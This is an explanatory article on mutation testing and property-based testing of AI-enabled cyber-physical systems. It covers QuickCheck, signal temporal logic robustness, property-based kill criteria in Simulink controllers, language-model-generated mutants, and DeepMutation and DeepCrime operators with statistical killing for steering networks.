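# Mutation testing and property-based testing of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

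## What mutation testing and property-based testing do

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by planting artificial faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect. Property-based testing replaces hand-picked test inputs with code that generates many inputs, and it checks one general rule on every run. Both methods come from ordinary software, and engineers now also apply them to cars, robots, aircraft and industrial controllers that contain neural networks.

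Such machines are cyber-physical systems, a term that Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use for systems that an embedded computer monitors or controls. A cyber-physical system is AI-enabled when its software includes at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training. Bartocci and colleagues also hold that complete formal verification of cyber-physical systems is impossible, because they interact with a world for which no exact model exists. Engineers therefore simulate a finite number of runs and hope that these cover an infinite space of behaviours well enough. Mutation testing can partly measure whether the runs are adequate, and property-based testing produces them with less effort.

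The running example, with invented numbers, is a car driving towards a stopped van. Many times a second, a camera takes an image and a neural network uses it to estimate the distance to the van. A controller brakes hard once the estimate falls below 25 m. In the test run, the car stops 3.0 m short of the van. The network is the learned component, and the controller is a few lines of ordinary code. Misbehaviour means that the car as a whole breaks a stated requirement, for instance by stopping too close to the van. An estimate that is half a metre off is a wrong network output, but the car may still meet its requirements.

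### Mutation testing

A mutation operator is a rule that states what kind of fault to seed and where. In ordinary code, it might replace a plus with a minus. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that takes a program and a location, and alters the program there if the location permits. The altered copy is a mutant. In the toy car, the operator "add a constant to a signal" can be applied to the network's estimate. Mutant A adds 0.4 m, so the car brakes 0.4 m too late and stops 2.6 m from the van. Mutant B adds 1.5 m, so the car stops 1.5 m from the van.

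A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one test tells it apart from the original. What counts as telling apart is a choice that each study has to state. A mutant that no test in the set kills is live, and the engineer has learned about a fault that the tests would miss. Some live mutants are harmless, however. If an operator replaces the gap with its absolute value, and the gap is never negative, then the mutant does exactly what the original does on every possible input. This is an equivalent mutant. An invalid mutant does not even compile. The mutation score leaves out both kinds:

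$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{valid mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

Suppose an engineer makes ten mutants of the car's software. One does not compile, one is equivalent, and the tests kill six of the other eight. The score is 6/8, or 75%.

The denominator is the least reliable part of this formula because no algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant. People inspect the surviving mutants by hand, or run a long search for tests that kill them and treat any that still survive as equivalent. The score is too low if they miss an equivalent mutant and too high if they label a killable one as equivalent. Redundant mutants also distort the score, because five mutants that are always killed together count as five but test little more than one of them would.

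A test kills a mutant only if four conditions are met. First, the run must reach the altered code. A fault in a branch for wet roads never runs if every test uses a dry road. Second, the fault must change the program's internal state. Third, the changed state must propagate to the output. If the brake is already at its maximum, a fault that increases the braking command by 10% changes a value inside the controller but doesn't affect the vehicle's motion. Fourth, the oracle, which decides whether a run passed or failed, must check the part of the output that went wrong. A test that checks only for a collision will pass both mutant A and mutant B. Weak mutation testing counts a mutant as killed once the second condition is met, while strong mutation testing requires a visible difference in the output.

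The classical argument that planted faults reveal something about real ones rests on two assumptions. One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) sets out the logic. Suppose a program P gives the right answer on all the test data, and every program in the set of programs close to P is either equivalent to P or gives a different answer from P on at least one test. By the hypothesis, some program Q in that set is correct. P and Q are both right on all the test data, so they agree on every test. They must therefore be equivalent, which means P is correct too.

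The argument is valid, but the set of all close programs is far too large to test against. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that tests which detect simple seeded faults also detect most complex real ones. It lets the engineer test against only the programs that differ from P by a single simple change. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, presented the effect as an observation that could save work during testing.

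Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for one narrow class of programs, decision tables. A decision table lists rules such as "if condition 1 holds and condition 2 does not, take actions 1 and 3", and a rule may mark a condition as irrelevant. A mutant changes one of these "don't care" entries into a yes or a no. They showed that test data which cover every rule and kill all non-equivalent mutants of a table also distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof needs several assumptions, the most restrictive being that no two rules prescribe the same actions. They also showed that the effect can fail without that assumption. In their example, eight inputs kill all the mutants of one table, and a second table agrees with the first on those eight inputs but differs on another. Whether the effect holds therefore depends on the kind of program and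 the kind of mutant, and has to be checked again for each new kind. A good deal of evidence supports it for conventional software.

### Property-based testing

An ordinary unit test fixes one input and the exact answer. Etemadi, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Property-based Test Generation for Guardrailing Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a small example with Python's power function: the test calls it with −3 and 2 and checks that the result is 9. If the test passes, the engineer has learned something about −3. A property-based test of the same function draws many integers, squares each one and checks that the result is positive. Formally, for a function f with input space X, the claim under test is

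$$\forall x \in X:\; P(x, f)$$

where P is the property, a rule that must hold on every run in the stated range. Etemadi and colleagues split such a test into three parts. The generator produces inputs, the test body runs the program and collects data about its behaviour, and the assertion checks the property on those data. Nobody has to supply the answer for each input. (The property as worded is in fact false, since the square of zero is zero. A generator that draws zero exposes the slip, while the test with −3 never would.)

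Property-based testing goes back to *QuickCheck*, a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell (Claessen and Hughes, 2000). The programmer writes a property as a function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck tries it on 100 random inputs by default. In one example from the paper, the property is that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer forgets to swap the order, QuickCheck reports the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample after a single test. Joining these lists and then reversing the result gives [1, −2, 2], whereas reversing each and joining them in the original order gives [2, 1, −2].

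In that case the program was correct and the error was in the property. Claessen and Hughes found this to be common, with the errors in their work divided roughly equally among the generator, the property and the program.

Passing a hundred tests shows little if the generator produces inputs that are all alike. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. They had QuickCheck generate random lists and discard the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but 49% of the lists were empty and 32% had a single element, because short lists are far more likely to be sorted by chance. They fixed this with a generator that builds sorted lists directly. The toy car has the same problem. If a generator draws starting speeds and distances at random, most runs may have so much room to spare that no plausible fault would matter.

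QuickCheck does not measure coverage, and Claessen and Hughes warn that many inadequate tests can give a false sense of security. Mutation testing can help check whether the tests are adequate. If the engineer seeds faults and the property-based test still passes, either the property is too weak or the generator never reaches the faults.

When a random input fails, it is usually large and messy. The car's generator might find a failure at 23.7 m/s in light rain with a low sun and two parked lorries. Shrinking helps find which of these details matter by simplifying the input step by step for as long as the failure persists. In the QuickCheck paper, shrinking appears as an extension by a user, Andy Gill, who added a function that lists smaller variants of a failing input for the tool to try.

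*Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) describes how Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for property-based testing, shrinks failing inputs without a separate function for each type of input. A random generator turns a sequence of coin flips into an input. Hypothesis shortens and simplifies the sequence and runs the generator again, keeping the change if the new input still triggers the failure. It chooses shorter sequences over longer ones and, among sequences of equal length, the one that comes first in dictionary order. In the paper's example, a program crashes on unbalanced binary trees. The first failing tree comes from 25 coin flips and has 12 branching points. After three successful reductions, seven flips remain, and they produce a tree with three branching points, the smallest that shows the fault. Because the generator builds every reduced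 input, shrinking cannot produce an input that the generator would not allow.

### Properties of signals that change over time

A requirement on a car concerns quantities that vary during a run. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements of this sort. An STL formula compares signals with numbers and joins the comparisons with "not", "and" and "or". It also has operators for time, chiefly "always", "eventually" and "until", which can carry a time limit. The toy property "the gap always exceeds 2 m" becomes

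$$\varphi = \square\,(\text{gap} > 2)$$

where the square stands for "always".

A program can check such a formula against a recorded run and return yes or no. It can also return a number, the STL robustness, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the property. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the rules in their current form. A comparison "value at least threshold" scores the value minus the threshold. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" works like a long chain of "and" along the time axis, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains, so it takes the smallest score in the whole run:

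$$\rho(\varphi) = \min_t\,(\text{gap}(t) - 2)$$

For the three versions of the car this gives:

| Version | Smallest gap | Robustness | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 m | +1.0 | holds |
| Mutant A | 2.6 m | +0.6 | holds |
| Mutant B | 1.5 m | −0.5 | broken |

A run satisfies the property if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A run with zero robustness can also violate the property, as when the gap must exceed 2 m and is exactly 2 m.

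Mutants A and B both produce different output from the original, but only B breaks the property. A test that compares outputs kills both mutants, while a test that checks the property kills only B. The mutation score therefore depends on how a study defines a kill. Bartocci and colleagues developed a stricter form of mutation testing in which a mutant counts as killed only if a test shows that it breaks the property.

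Robustness gives more information than a verdict because it shows that A came closer to a violation than the original did, but it is a crude measure. "Always" keeps only the worst moment, so a car that is too close for a tenth of a second scores the same as one that is equally close for a minute. The score also depends on the choice of units. If the car must also keep its deceleration below 8 m/s² and the original peaks at 7.7, the combined robustness is the smaller of 1.0 (metres) and 0.3 (metres per second squared), which have no common scale. Writing the deceleration limit in centimetres per second squared would turn the 0.3 into 30 and raise the combined score to 1.0, with no change in the car.

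### What changes with a learned component

Both methods were first developed for programs that people write line by line. The most important part of the toy car is a network whose logic lies in trained weights. The code around those weights multiplies and adds, and is the same in a good network and a bad one, so swapping a plus for a minus there tests very little. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes the operators that researchers use instead, which perturb weights, remove neurons or tamper with the training data. The competent programmer hypothesis fits these operators poorly, because no programmer typed the weights, and it is far from obvious that a network trained without rainy images is "close" to a correct one in the way that a program with a misplaced sign is. Shin also points out that evidence for the coupling effect comes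 mainly from conventional software, and calls for controlled experiments on driving systems.

A second difficulty with retraining is that two trainings on identical data give different networks, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. If an engineer corrupts some training images and trains again, the new network will differ from the original whether or not the corruption did any harm. A single differing output therefore doesn't show that the corruption caused the difference. For this reason, some studies use statistical killing, which counts a mutant as killed only if repeated trainings of the original and the mutant differ significantly.

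Runs can vary even when the model's weights are fixed. Shin lists floating-point errors, process scheduling and the game engine's set-up as reasons a driving simulator may not reproduce a run exactly. This variation also makes shrinking less reliable. Hypothesis can rebuild an input exactly from the random choices that generated it, but if the simulator varies, the failure may not recur, and the shrinker may then reject a valid simplification.

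A tester also needs to decide what the right output would have been. A simulator gives the true gap to the van, but it can't give a single correct brake pressure for each instant, because many would be acceptable. Properties avoid this problem, and Etemadi and colleagues give that as a reason for using them on cyber-physical systems. However, a property checks only what its author thought to include. For example, a car that stops in the middle of a motorway, 40 m short of the van, satisfies the 2 m rule with a robustness of +38.

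The feedback loop between the machine and its surroundings is the hardest difference from ordinary software to handle. A function that reverses a list doesn't affect its next input, but the car's braking determines where the camera will be a moment later, and therefore what the network will see. Once mutant A brakes later than the original, the two receive different images, so comparing their outputs image by image no longer makes sense. A small error may grow as the car moves into situations that its training never covered. It may also disappear, because the next estimate corrects it or because, as Shin notes of driving systems, a safety mechanism absorbs the fault. The loop also limits generators. A generator for the toy car can choose the starting speed, the distance and the weather, but every image after the first depends on what the car has done since the start. To test a dangerous moment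 ten seconds into a run, an engineer has to find starting conditions that lead to it.

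## Mutants judged by a safety property in Simulink controllers

Bartocci and colleagues argue in *Property-Based Mutation Testing* that counting kills like that of toy mutant A, which changes the output but breaks no rule, overstates how well a set of tests guards a safety requirement. They tried their stricter criterion on two controllers built in Simulink, a graphical environment from MathWorks. A Simulink model is a diagram in which each block performs an operation, such as adding two signals, and each line carries a signal from one block to another. Engineers draw both the controller and the machine it controls this way, then simulate them together.

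Ordinary mutation testing is too easy to satisfy on Simulink diagrams. Most blocks compute something at every time step, so nearly any test executes the fault, and the fault usually affects the output at least slightly. A speed change of a fraction of a mile per hour is then enough to kill the mutant.

### A kill that requires a violation

Write $P$ for the original, $p$ for the mutant and $O(t, P)$ for the signals that $P$ produces on test $t$. The test kills the mutant with respect to a property $\varphi$ if

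$$O(t, P) \models \varphi \quad \text{and} \quad O(t, p) \not\models \varphi$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". The condition on the original keeps out tests that prove nothing. If the toy car starts so close to the van that even the original stops only 1 m short, every late-braking mutant breaks the 2 m rule too, and the violation reveals nothing about the seeded fault.

A mutant is trivially different with respect to $\varphi$ if no possible test kills it in this sense. All equivalent mutants belong here. So does a mutant that changes the output but can never break the property, for example one that only rounds the speed on the dashboard. The property-based score leaves such mutants out:

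$$\text{MS}_\varphi = \frac{\text{mutants killed with respect to } \varphi}{\text{mutants not trivially different with respect to } \varphi}$$

Suppose the toy car has only mutants A and B, and the only test is the run on a dry road. B breaks the 2 m rule and A does not, so the score is 1/2, provided that some other test could kill A. On a wet road, the original stops 2.2 m short and A stops 1.8 m short, so adding that run kills A and raises the score to 2/2. The engineer could have learned from A's survival on the dry road that the tests stayed too far from the limit.

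### Faults in lines and blocks

*FIM* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) describes the open-source tool that produced the mutants. The tool offers ten line mutations, which insert a block into a line to alter its signal, and five block mutations, which replace one block with another. Line mutations can flip the sign of a signal, take its absolute value, add noise or a constant offset, delay it, freeze it at its last correct value or set it to zero, among other things. Block mutations exchange one comparison for another, one logical operator for another, a sum for a product (or the reverse), or a plus for a minus. Toy mutants A and B have offset faults on the line that leaves the network.

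Each fault has a switch, a start time and a duration. FIM can write a separate copy of the model for each fault, or put all the faults into one copy and leave them off until the engineer needs them. On a model of an aircraft's elevator controls, the single copy took 0.92 seconds per fault and the separate copies took 2.87. A single copy also lets the engineer study several faults at once, but in the 2023 experiment every mutant had only one fault, which stayed active for the whole run.

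FIM could not alter look-up tables, which store the numbers a controller reads for given inputs. For the experiment, Bartocci and colleagues added two operators, one that sets a table entry to zero and one that swaps two neighbouring entries.

### The search for a killing test

To estimate the denominator of the score, Bartocci and colleagues search for a killing test for each mutant. Let $s$ be the signal at the location of the fault and $s'$ its altered version, each sampled at $k$ moments. The search problem is

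$$\max_t \; D(s, s') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (s_i - s'_i)^2}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \rho(O(t,P), \varphi) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \rho(O(t,p), \varphi) < 0$$

where $\rho$ is the STL robustness. The two constraints restate the definition of a kill. The distance steers the search towards inputs for which the fault makes a large difference on the spot. Flipping the sign of a signal does little while the signal is near zero, for instance, so the search favours inputs that make it large.

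The procedure starts from a random population of tests. It runs each test on the original and the mutant, measures the distance, and applies a penalty if the test breaks a constraint. An optimiser called the Blood Coagulation Algorithm then moves the tests through the input space, and the cycle repeats. Yadav (2024), in *From Fault Injection to Formal Verification*, compares this algorithm to particle swarm optimisation, a standard method in which many candidate solutions move through the search space together. The search ends at the first test that meets both constraints, or when its budget runs out. It therefore doesn't find the largest possible distance, but this isn't necessary because any test that meets the constraints kills the mutant.

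Bartocci and colleagues ran the search thirty times with a limit of 1,000 iterations. They concede that a failed search proves nothing about a mutant. The procedure also cannot replace ordinary test generation, because it requires the location of the fault as input.

### Two controllers, two kinds of test

One of the two models is an automatic transmission with 65 blocks. Its inputs are throttle and brake, and its property limits the vehicle speed $v$ to 120 mph and the engine speed $\omega$ to 4,500 revolutions per minute:

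$$\square\,\big((v \le 120) \land (\omega \le 4500)\big)$$

The other, with 825 blocks, controls an aircraft's elevators, the hinged surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Whenever the pilot's command rises past 0.09, the measured elevator position must come within 0.02 of the command in at most two time units and then stay there for one:

$$\square\,\big(\uparrow(\text{cmd} \ge 0.09) \rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,2]}\,\square_{[0,1]}\,(|\text{cmd} - \text{pos}| \le 0.02)\big)$$

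Here the up arrow marks the moment the command crosses the threshold, and the diamond means "eventually". Both controllers are conventional, and neither model contains a neural network.

The transmission had 60 mutants, of which 13 were equivalent, and the aircraft had 100, of which 17 were equivalent. The equivalent mutants took the absolute value of signals that are never negative. The search found a test that broke the property for each of the remaining 47 transmission mutants and 83 aircraft mutants. The two scores therefore have the same denominator within each of these systems, but they may not in others.

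Bartocci and colleagues compared two ways of generating tests. Adaptive random testing spreads inputs evenly over the permitted range without using the property. For each mutant, falsification searches for an input that makes the mutant violate the property. The random suites had 30 tests for the transmission and 50 for the aircraft, and the falsification suites had twice as many.

| Model | Tests | Killed by a different output | Killed by violating the property |
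|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Random | 47/47 (100%) | 25/47 (53%) |
| Transmission | Falsification | 46/47 (98%) | 27/47 (57%) |
| Aircraft | Random | 74/83 (89%) | 39/83 (47%) |
| Aircraft | Falsification | 70/83 (84%) | 35/83 (42%) |

On the transmission, the random tests killed all 47 mutants by the ordinary criterion, but only 25 (53%) by the property. The other 22 mutants changed the output in at least one test, but none exceeded a speed limit in a test where the original stayed within it. If the real controller had one of those 22 faults, an engineer who checked only the speed limits would miss it in all 30 tests, despite the ordinary score of 100%.

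Under the ordinary criterion, a single random test could kill every mutant that the whole random suite killed. Killing mutants with respect to the property required more varied tests, though still not many. Four tests from the search were enough for all 47 transmission mutants, and twelve for all 83 aircraft mutants.

### Which faults were hard to expose

Bartocci and colleagues break the property-based results down by operator, for both models together. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

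| Operator | Mutants | Killed by random tests | Killed by falsification | Killed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30 | 20 | 21 | 9 |
| Offset | 30 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Negation | 30 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| Absolute value | 30 | all equivalent | all equivalent | n/a |
| Comparison replaced | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum to product | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Product to sum | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Plus or minus replaced | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
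| Look-up table | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The absolute-value operator was useless on both models. *Fault Injection for Simulink-based CPS Models* (Yadav, Mandrioli et al., 2025), a critique co-written by two of the 2023 team, attributes useless faults like these to the tools' lack of semantic awareness. FIM inserts a fault regardless of which values the signal can take.

The ten mutants with replaced comparisons were the hardest to expose. They had exactly the same robustness as the original on every test in both suites, and only the dedicated search killed them. Negations were also hard to expose. There were 17 survivors, and the aircraft has 17 negations, all in a single hydraulic actuator. The tests easily disturb the signals there, but a later signal, the piston force, masks any change that is too small.

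Bartocci and colleagues describe the look-up table faults as easy to kill, with one exception. That is true of the random tests, which killed six of the seven, but the falsification tests killed only two.

### Why the targeted tests did no better

The falsification tests scored slightly higher than the random tests on the transmission and slightly lower on the aircraft, even though they were aimed at violating the property and the score counts violations. Both suites killed the same 60 of the 130 killable mutants. Falsification alone killed two more, a noise fault and an offset fault in the transmission. The random tests alone killed another four, all look-up table faults in the aircraft. These six mutants are too few to rank the two methods, and the published table gives a single count per suite with no spread across repeated runs.

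Falsification may have found no violation in the 64 mutants that escaped both suites. It may also have found inputs that make the original violate the property too, because it considers only the mutant's behaviour, and such tests don't count as kills. Bartocci and colleagues do not separate these causes. Unlike falsification, their own search requires the original to pass and measures the distance at the fault. It killed all 64, but the experiment can't show how much each addition helped.

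Two models with one property each are enough to show that a high ordinary score doesn't imply good protection of a safety requirement, but they can't establish how large the gap usually is. The score based on the property depends on the property's threshold. If the toy car had to stop at least 2.8 m from the van instead of 2 m, the dry-road test alone would kill both A and B, because the original stops at 3.0 m. The mutants are also less varied than their number suggests, since many share a component, as the aircraft's 17 negations do.

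Zhang, Ghobari and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap in *Simulink Mutation Testing using CodeBERT*, where they applied both criteria to five models, including the transmission and the aircraft. For mutants made with FIM, the score fell from 361/402 (90%) by the ordinary criterion to 315/402 (78%) by the property-based one, a drop of 12 points, compared with 40 to 47 in the 2023 experiment. Two differences in the set-up favoured a higher score. They chose the tests that killed the most mutants out of a larger pool of tests, and they checked 53 requirements in total, 32 of them on a controller for two liquid tanks. A mutant has more chances to violate a requirement when there are 32 of them than when there is only one.

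### Mutants from language models and bug records

That study was mainly meant to test whether a language model could make better mutants than fixed operators. Its tool, BERTiMuS, turns a Simulink diagram into text, hides one setting of a block and uses CodeBERT, a language model trained on program code, to fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues had first given CodeBERT further training on text from 2,611 Simulink models. In the tank controller, CodeBERT replaced the label for the low safety level with the label for the high one. The resulting Simulink model compiles but violates a requirement.

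About 80% of the mutants compiled, leaving 387. Ten mutation patterns known from the literature could have produced all of them, so the language model contributed plausible instances of known fault types but no new types.

To compare the tools, Zhang and colleagues selected a minimal set of tests that killed as many of one tool's mutants as possible, and then ran those tests on the other tool's mutants. The winner depended on the kill criterion:

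| Mutants that the other tool's tests missed | Ordinary criterion | Property-based criterion |
|---|---|---|
| BERTiMuS mutants | 117 | 128 |
| FIM mutants | 193 | 61 |

FIM's mutants looked more demanding than BERTiMuS's under the usual criterion, which counts any difference in output as a kill, but the order reversed when a kill required violating a requirement. Comparing mutation tools for safety work by the usual criterion can therefore favor the wrong tool.

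*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) reports a larger experiment on Stateflow, the part of Simulink in which engineers draw control logic as states and transitions, and which FIM does not cover. Eight language models received state charts as text and returned 38,400 mutants of four systems: an automatic door, a fridge, a lift and a pacemaker. The models worked up to 13 times faster than a program with 19 hand-written operators and produced significantly fewer equivalent and duplicate mutants. Some of their mutants failed because they referred to nonexistent elements or contained syntax errors. Valle and colleagues count a mutant as killed when its output differs from the original's, so their results do not show how many of the mutants could break a safety requirement.

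*Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues, 2026) describes MUT4SLX, a tool whose 46 mutation operators imitate real faults recorded in an industrial bug database. The researchers tried it on three models from DUCO, a Belgian maker of ventilation systems. A mutant counted as killed when it triggered an assertion, a block in the model that compares the result with the expected one. This criterion is stricter than counting any difference in output as a kill, but the assertions check expected results in particular scenarios and are not necessarily general safety rules.

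The existing tests killed 250 of 459 mutants, with scores of 82%, 41% and 96% on the three models. These totals include equivalent mutants, so the true scores may be higher. On the model that scored 41%, the best single test reached 40%, and the other twenty added almost nothing. Kavak and colleagues also say it is a major challenge that mutation tools don't link surviving mutants to requirements. A property-based score provides that link because each score belongs to a stated property.

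### Shin's criticism

Shin objects that property-based mutation testing does not systematically derive its faults from a hazard analysis, a structured study of how a system could cause harm. This is true of the 2023 experiment, because FIM's designers took most of its faults from four earlier tools and the rest from standard operator replacements. A score of 57% is therefore a share of the faults that the tool inserted, and is weak evidence of the share of known hazards that the tests cover.

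The definitions, however, work with any set of mutation operators. An engineer whose hazard analysis lists "the position sensor reports late" can add a delay to that sensor's signal and use the same kill criterion. MathWorks' *Simulink Fault Analyzer* already supports part of this work by letting engineers create formal links between injected faults and hazards. The objection therefore applies to the choice of faults, not to the kill criterion. Shin's own proposal for driving systems includes a nearly identical kill criterion.

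Shin also argues that the method covers only blocks and signals inside a single model and overlooks poor communication between modules. FIM includes faults for delayed signals and lost data packets, but none of the experiment's 160 mutants use them, so the criticism applies to the evidence so far, though not to the tool itself.

His remaining complaint, that the method ignores the feedback between controller and machine, is less convincing. The aircraft model contains hydraulic actuators and sensors as well as the controller, and the property concerns the measured position of the elevator. The experiment does lack a reaction from outside the model. The pilot's command is fixed in advance, so the simulation doesn't include a pilot who pulls harder when the elevator responds slowly.

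### Putting a neural network in the controller's place

Follow-up work has focused on conventional controllers, and nobody seems to have applied the criterion to a neural one yet. Zhang and colleagues describe no neural network in any of their five models. Yadav planned to use the criterion to judge a new measure of test coverage for Simulink diagrams.

Much of the method would carry over if an engineer replaced a controller block with a trained network. The kill criterion depends only on the signals that a run produces, not on how the controller computes them. Line faults, such as noise on a speed reading or an offset on a steering command, still work on the signals that enter and leave the network. The search for a killing test needs only simulations and recorded signals, so it could run unchanged, although a large network would make each simulation slower.

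FIM has no operator for faults inside the network, whether in the trained weights or in the training data. If a fault requires retraining, the definition becomes ambiguous, because it compares one original with one mutant, and a test that one trained original passes may fail on another. Equivalent mutants would also be harder to recognise. Bartocci and colleagues could dismiss 30 mutants because they knew that certain signals are never negative, but a single weight among thousands has no meaning that a person could interpret in this way.

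The quality of the original network also matters, because only tests that the original passes can kill a mutant. If a neural version of the toy car broke the 2 m rule from 40 of 100 starting positions, only the other 60 could contribute to the score, and fixing those failures would be more urgent than assessing the adequacy of the tests.

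## Seeded faults in neural networks that steer cars

A steering network takes an image from a camera at the front of a car and returns a steering angle. Developers train it to imitate earlier drives, using camera images that are each paired with the steering angle at that moment. The experiments below use a simulator from Udacity, an online education company, in which a car follows a road with no other traffic. In the Simulink experiments of Bartocci and colleagues, every fault was in a line or block that an engineer had drawn. A steering network's logic is instead in its trained weights, and a fault introduced either before or after training can change them.

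### Faults before and after training

To seed a fault before training, an engineer alters the images, the labels, the layers of the network, or settings such as the number of passes over the data. Training then produces the mutant. For instance, if a fifth of the images from left-hand bends are labelled with the steering angle for a right-hand bend, the network learns from these wrong examples along with the correct ones. Every such mutant requires at least one full training run.

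An engineer can also change a trained network directly, for example by adding noise to some weights or cutting a neuron's connections to the next layer. This requires no further training, so making hundreds of mutants takes little computation. But it is harder to think of a developer's mistake that would have this effect. In *DeepCrime* (2021), Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella call such changes unlikely in a real-world setting.

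Networks tolerate far more damage to their training data than to their finished weights. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, tried both kinds of fault on a Udacity steering network with 4,411 training images. Removing 10% of the images made no detectable difference, but removing 25% did. After training, shuffling the incoming weights of only 0.1% of the neurons made a detectable difference. At 0.5%, every test set they tried detected the fault, including one with only 55 images. This is probably because training fits the weights to whatever data remain, while nothing corrects weights that change afterwards.

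Jahangirova and Tonella also applied an ordinary Python mutation tool to the 52-line program that trains the steering network, which produced 70 mutants. They discarded 20, such as those that skipped the training or failed to save the network, and another 14 failed with errors. The test images killed 13 of the remaining 36. Across all five networks in the study, these ordinary mutations had little in common with operators designed for neural networks, apart from a few that deleted a layer.

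### Operators from MuNN to DeepCrime

Shen, Wan and Chen published an early set of operators, MuNN, in 2018. As Jahangirova and Tonella describe it, MuNN changes a trained network's weights or biases (constants that neurons add to their inputs), deletes neurons, and replaces activation functions, which turn a neuron's summed input into its output. Shen and colleagues measured how much each change reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, but gave no rule for when a mutant counts as killed.

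*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed eight mutation operators to apply before training and eight to apply after it. Before training, five operators duplicate, mislabel, remove, shuffle or add noise to some of the data, and three add a layer, remove a layer or remove activation functions. After training, five operators add random noise to weights, shuffle a neuron's incoming weights, silence a neuron, flip the sign of its output or swap two neurons, and three act on whole layers.

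Ma and colleagues found that a large test set kills almost any mutant if a single wrong answer counts as a kill. They therefore scored a test set by the share of mutant-class pairs it kills. Five mutants and ten image classes, for example, give 50 pairs. The test set kills a pair if it contains an image that the original network correctly assigns to that class and the mutant doesn't. This definition doesn't fit a steering network, which outputs a number rather than a class, although Ma and colleagues suggest that a tolerance on the error could replace the classes. They tested DeepMutation only on image classifiers, and they say its operators are not meant to simulate human mistakes.

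DeepMutation++ (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a successor to DeepMutation, mutates only trained networks. It has eight operators from the earlier tool and nine new ones for recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next.

DeepCrime's operators, by contrast, come from records of real faults. Humbatova and colleagues drew on material from three earlier studies, including questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, bug reports on GitHub and interviews with developers. They left out faults that always crash the program, because any test would reveal those. They derived 35 operators, and the tool implements 24 of them, all of which act before training. For example, the operators mislabel or remove data, lower the learning rate, cut training short or change the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise.

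| Tool | Faults seeded | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| MuNN (2018) | After training | 5 |
| DeepMutation (2018) | Before and after training | 8 and 8 |
| DeepMutation++ (2019) | After training | 17 |
| DeepCrime (2021) | Before training | 24 of 35 implemented |

Many operators need a strength, such as the share of images to remove. DeepCrime can find one by binary search. It starts with the most severe setting, removing 99%, and checks whether the training data can kill that mutant. If so, it tries the midpoint of the range, then continues in the lower half if that mutant is also killed or in the upper half if it survives. The search ends close to the weakest fault that is still detectable. The type of each fault therefore comes from real records but its severity does not, so a DeepCrime mutant may be milder or more severe than developers' actual mistakes. *An Empirical Study of the Realism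 of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compares real faults with mutants created before and after training.

### Statistical killing

With any mutation operator, the tester has to decide whether a drop in accuracy comes from the fault or from chance. The table below gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a steering network and two mutants. A prediction counts as accurate if it is within a set tolerance of the recorded steering angle.

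| Training | Original | Mutant C | Mutant D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 93 | 90 |
| 2 | 92 | 95 | 88 |
| 3 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| 4 | 93 | 96 | 89 |
| 5 | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| Mean | 94 | 94 | 90 |

A tester who trained each network only once would see mutant C score two points below the original and might declare it killed. In the second training, C scores three points above the original. Over five trainings the averages are equal, so the initial drop was due to chance. Mutant D scores three to five points below the original in all five trainings.

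Jahangirova and Tonella turned this comparison into a rule with five steps:

1. Pool the training and test images and split them at random several times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the original on each split, and make a mutant for each split, retraining it if the fault comes before training.
3. Measure every original and every mutant on the test images of its own split.
4. Compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect.
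5. Compute the effect size, which expresses the difference relative to the spread between trainings.

For the effect size they use Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{original}} - \bar{a}_{\text{mutant}}}{s}$$

where the two averages are the mean accuracies and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. A mutant counts as killed if $p < 0.05$ and $d$ is at least 0.2 in size. In the invented example, $s$ is 1.58 for both mutants. For C, $d$ is 0. For D it is 4/1.58, or about 2.5, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.004, so D is killed.

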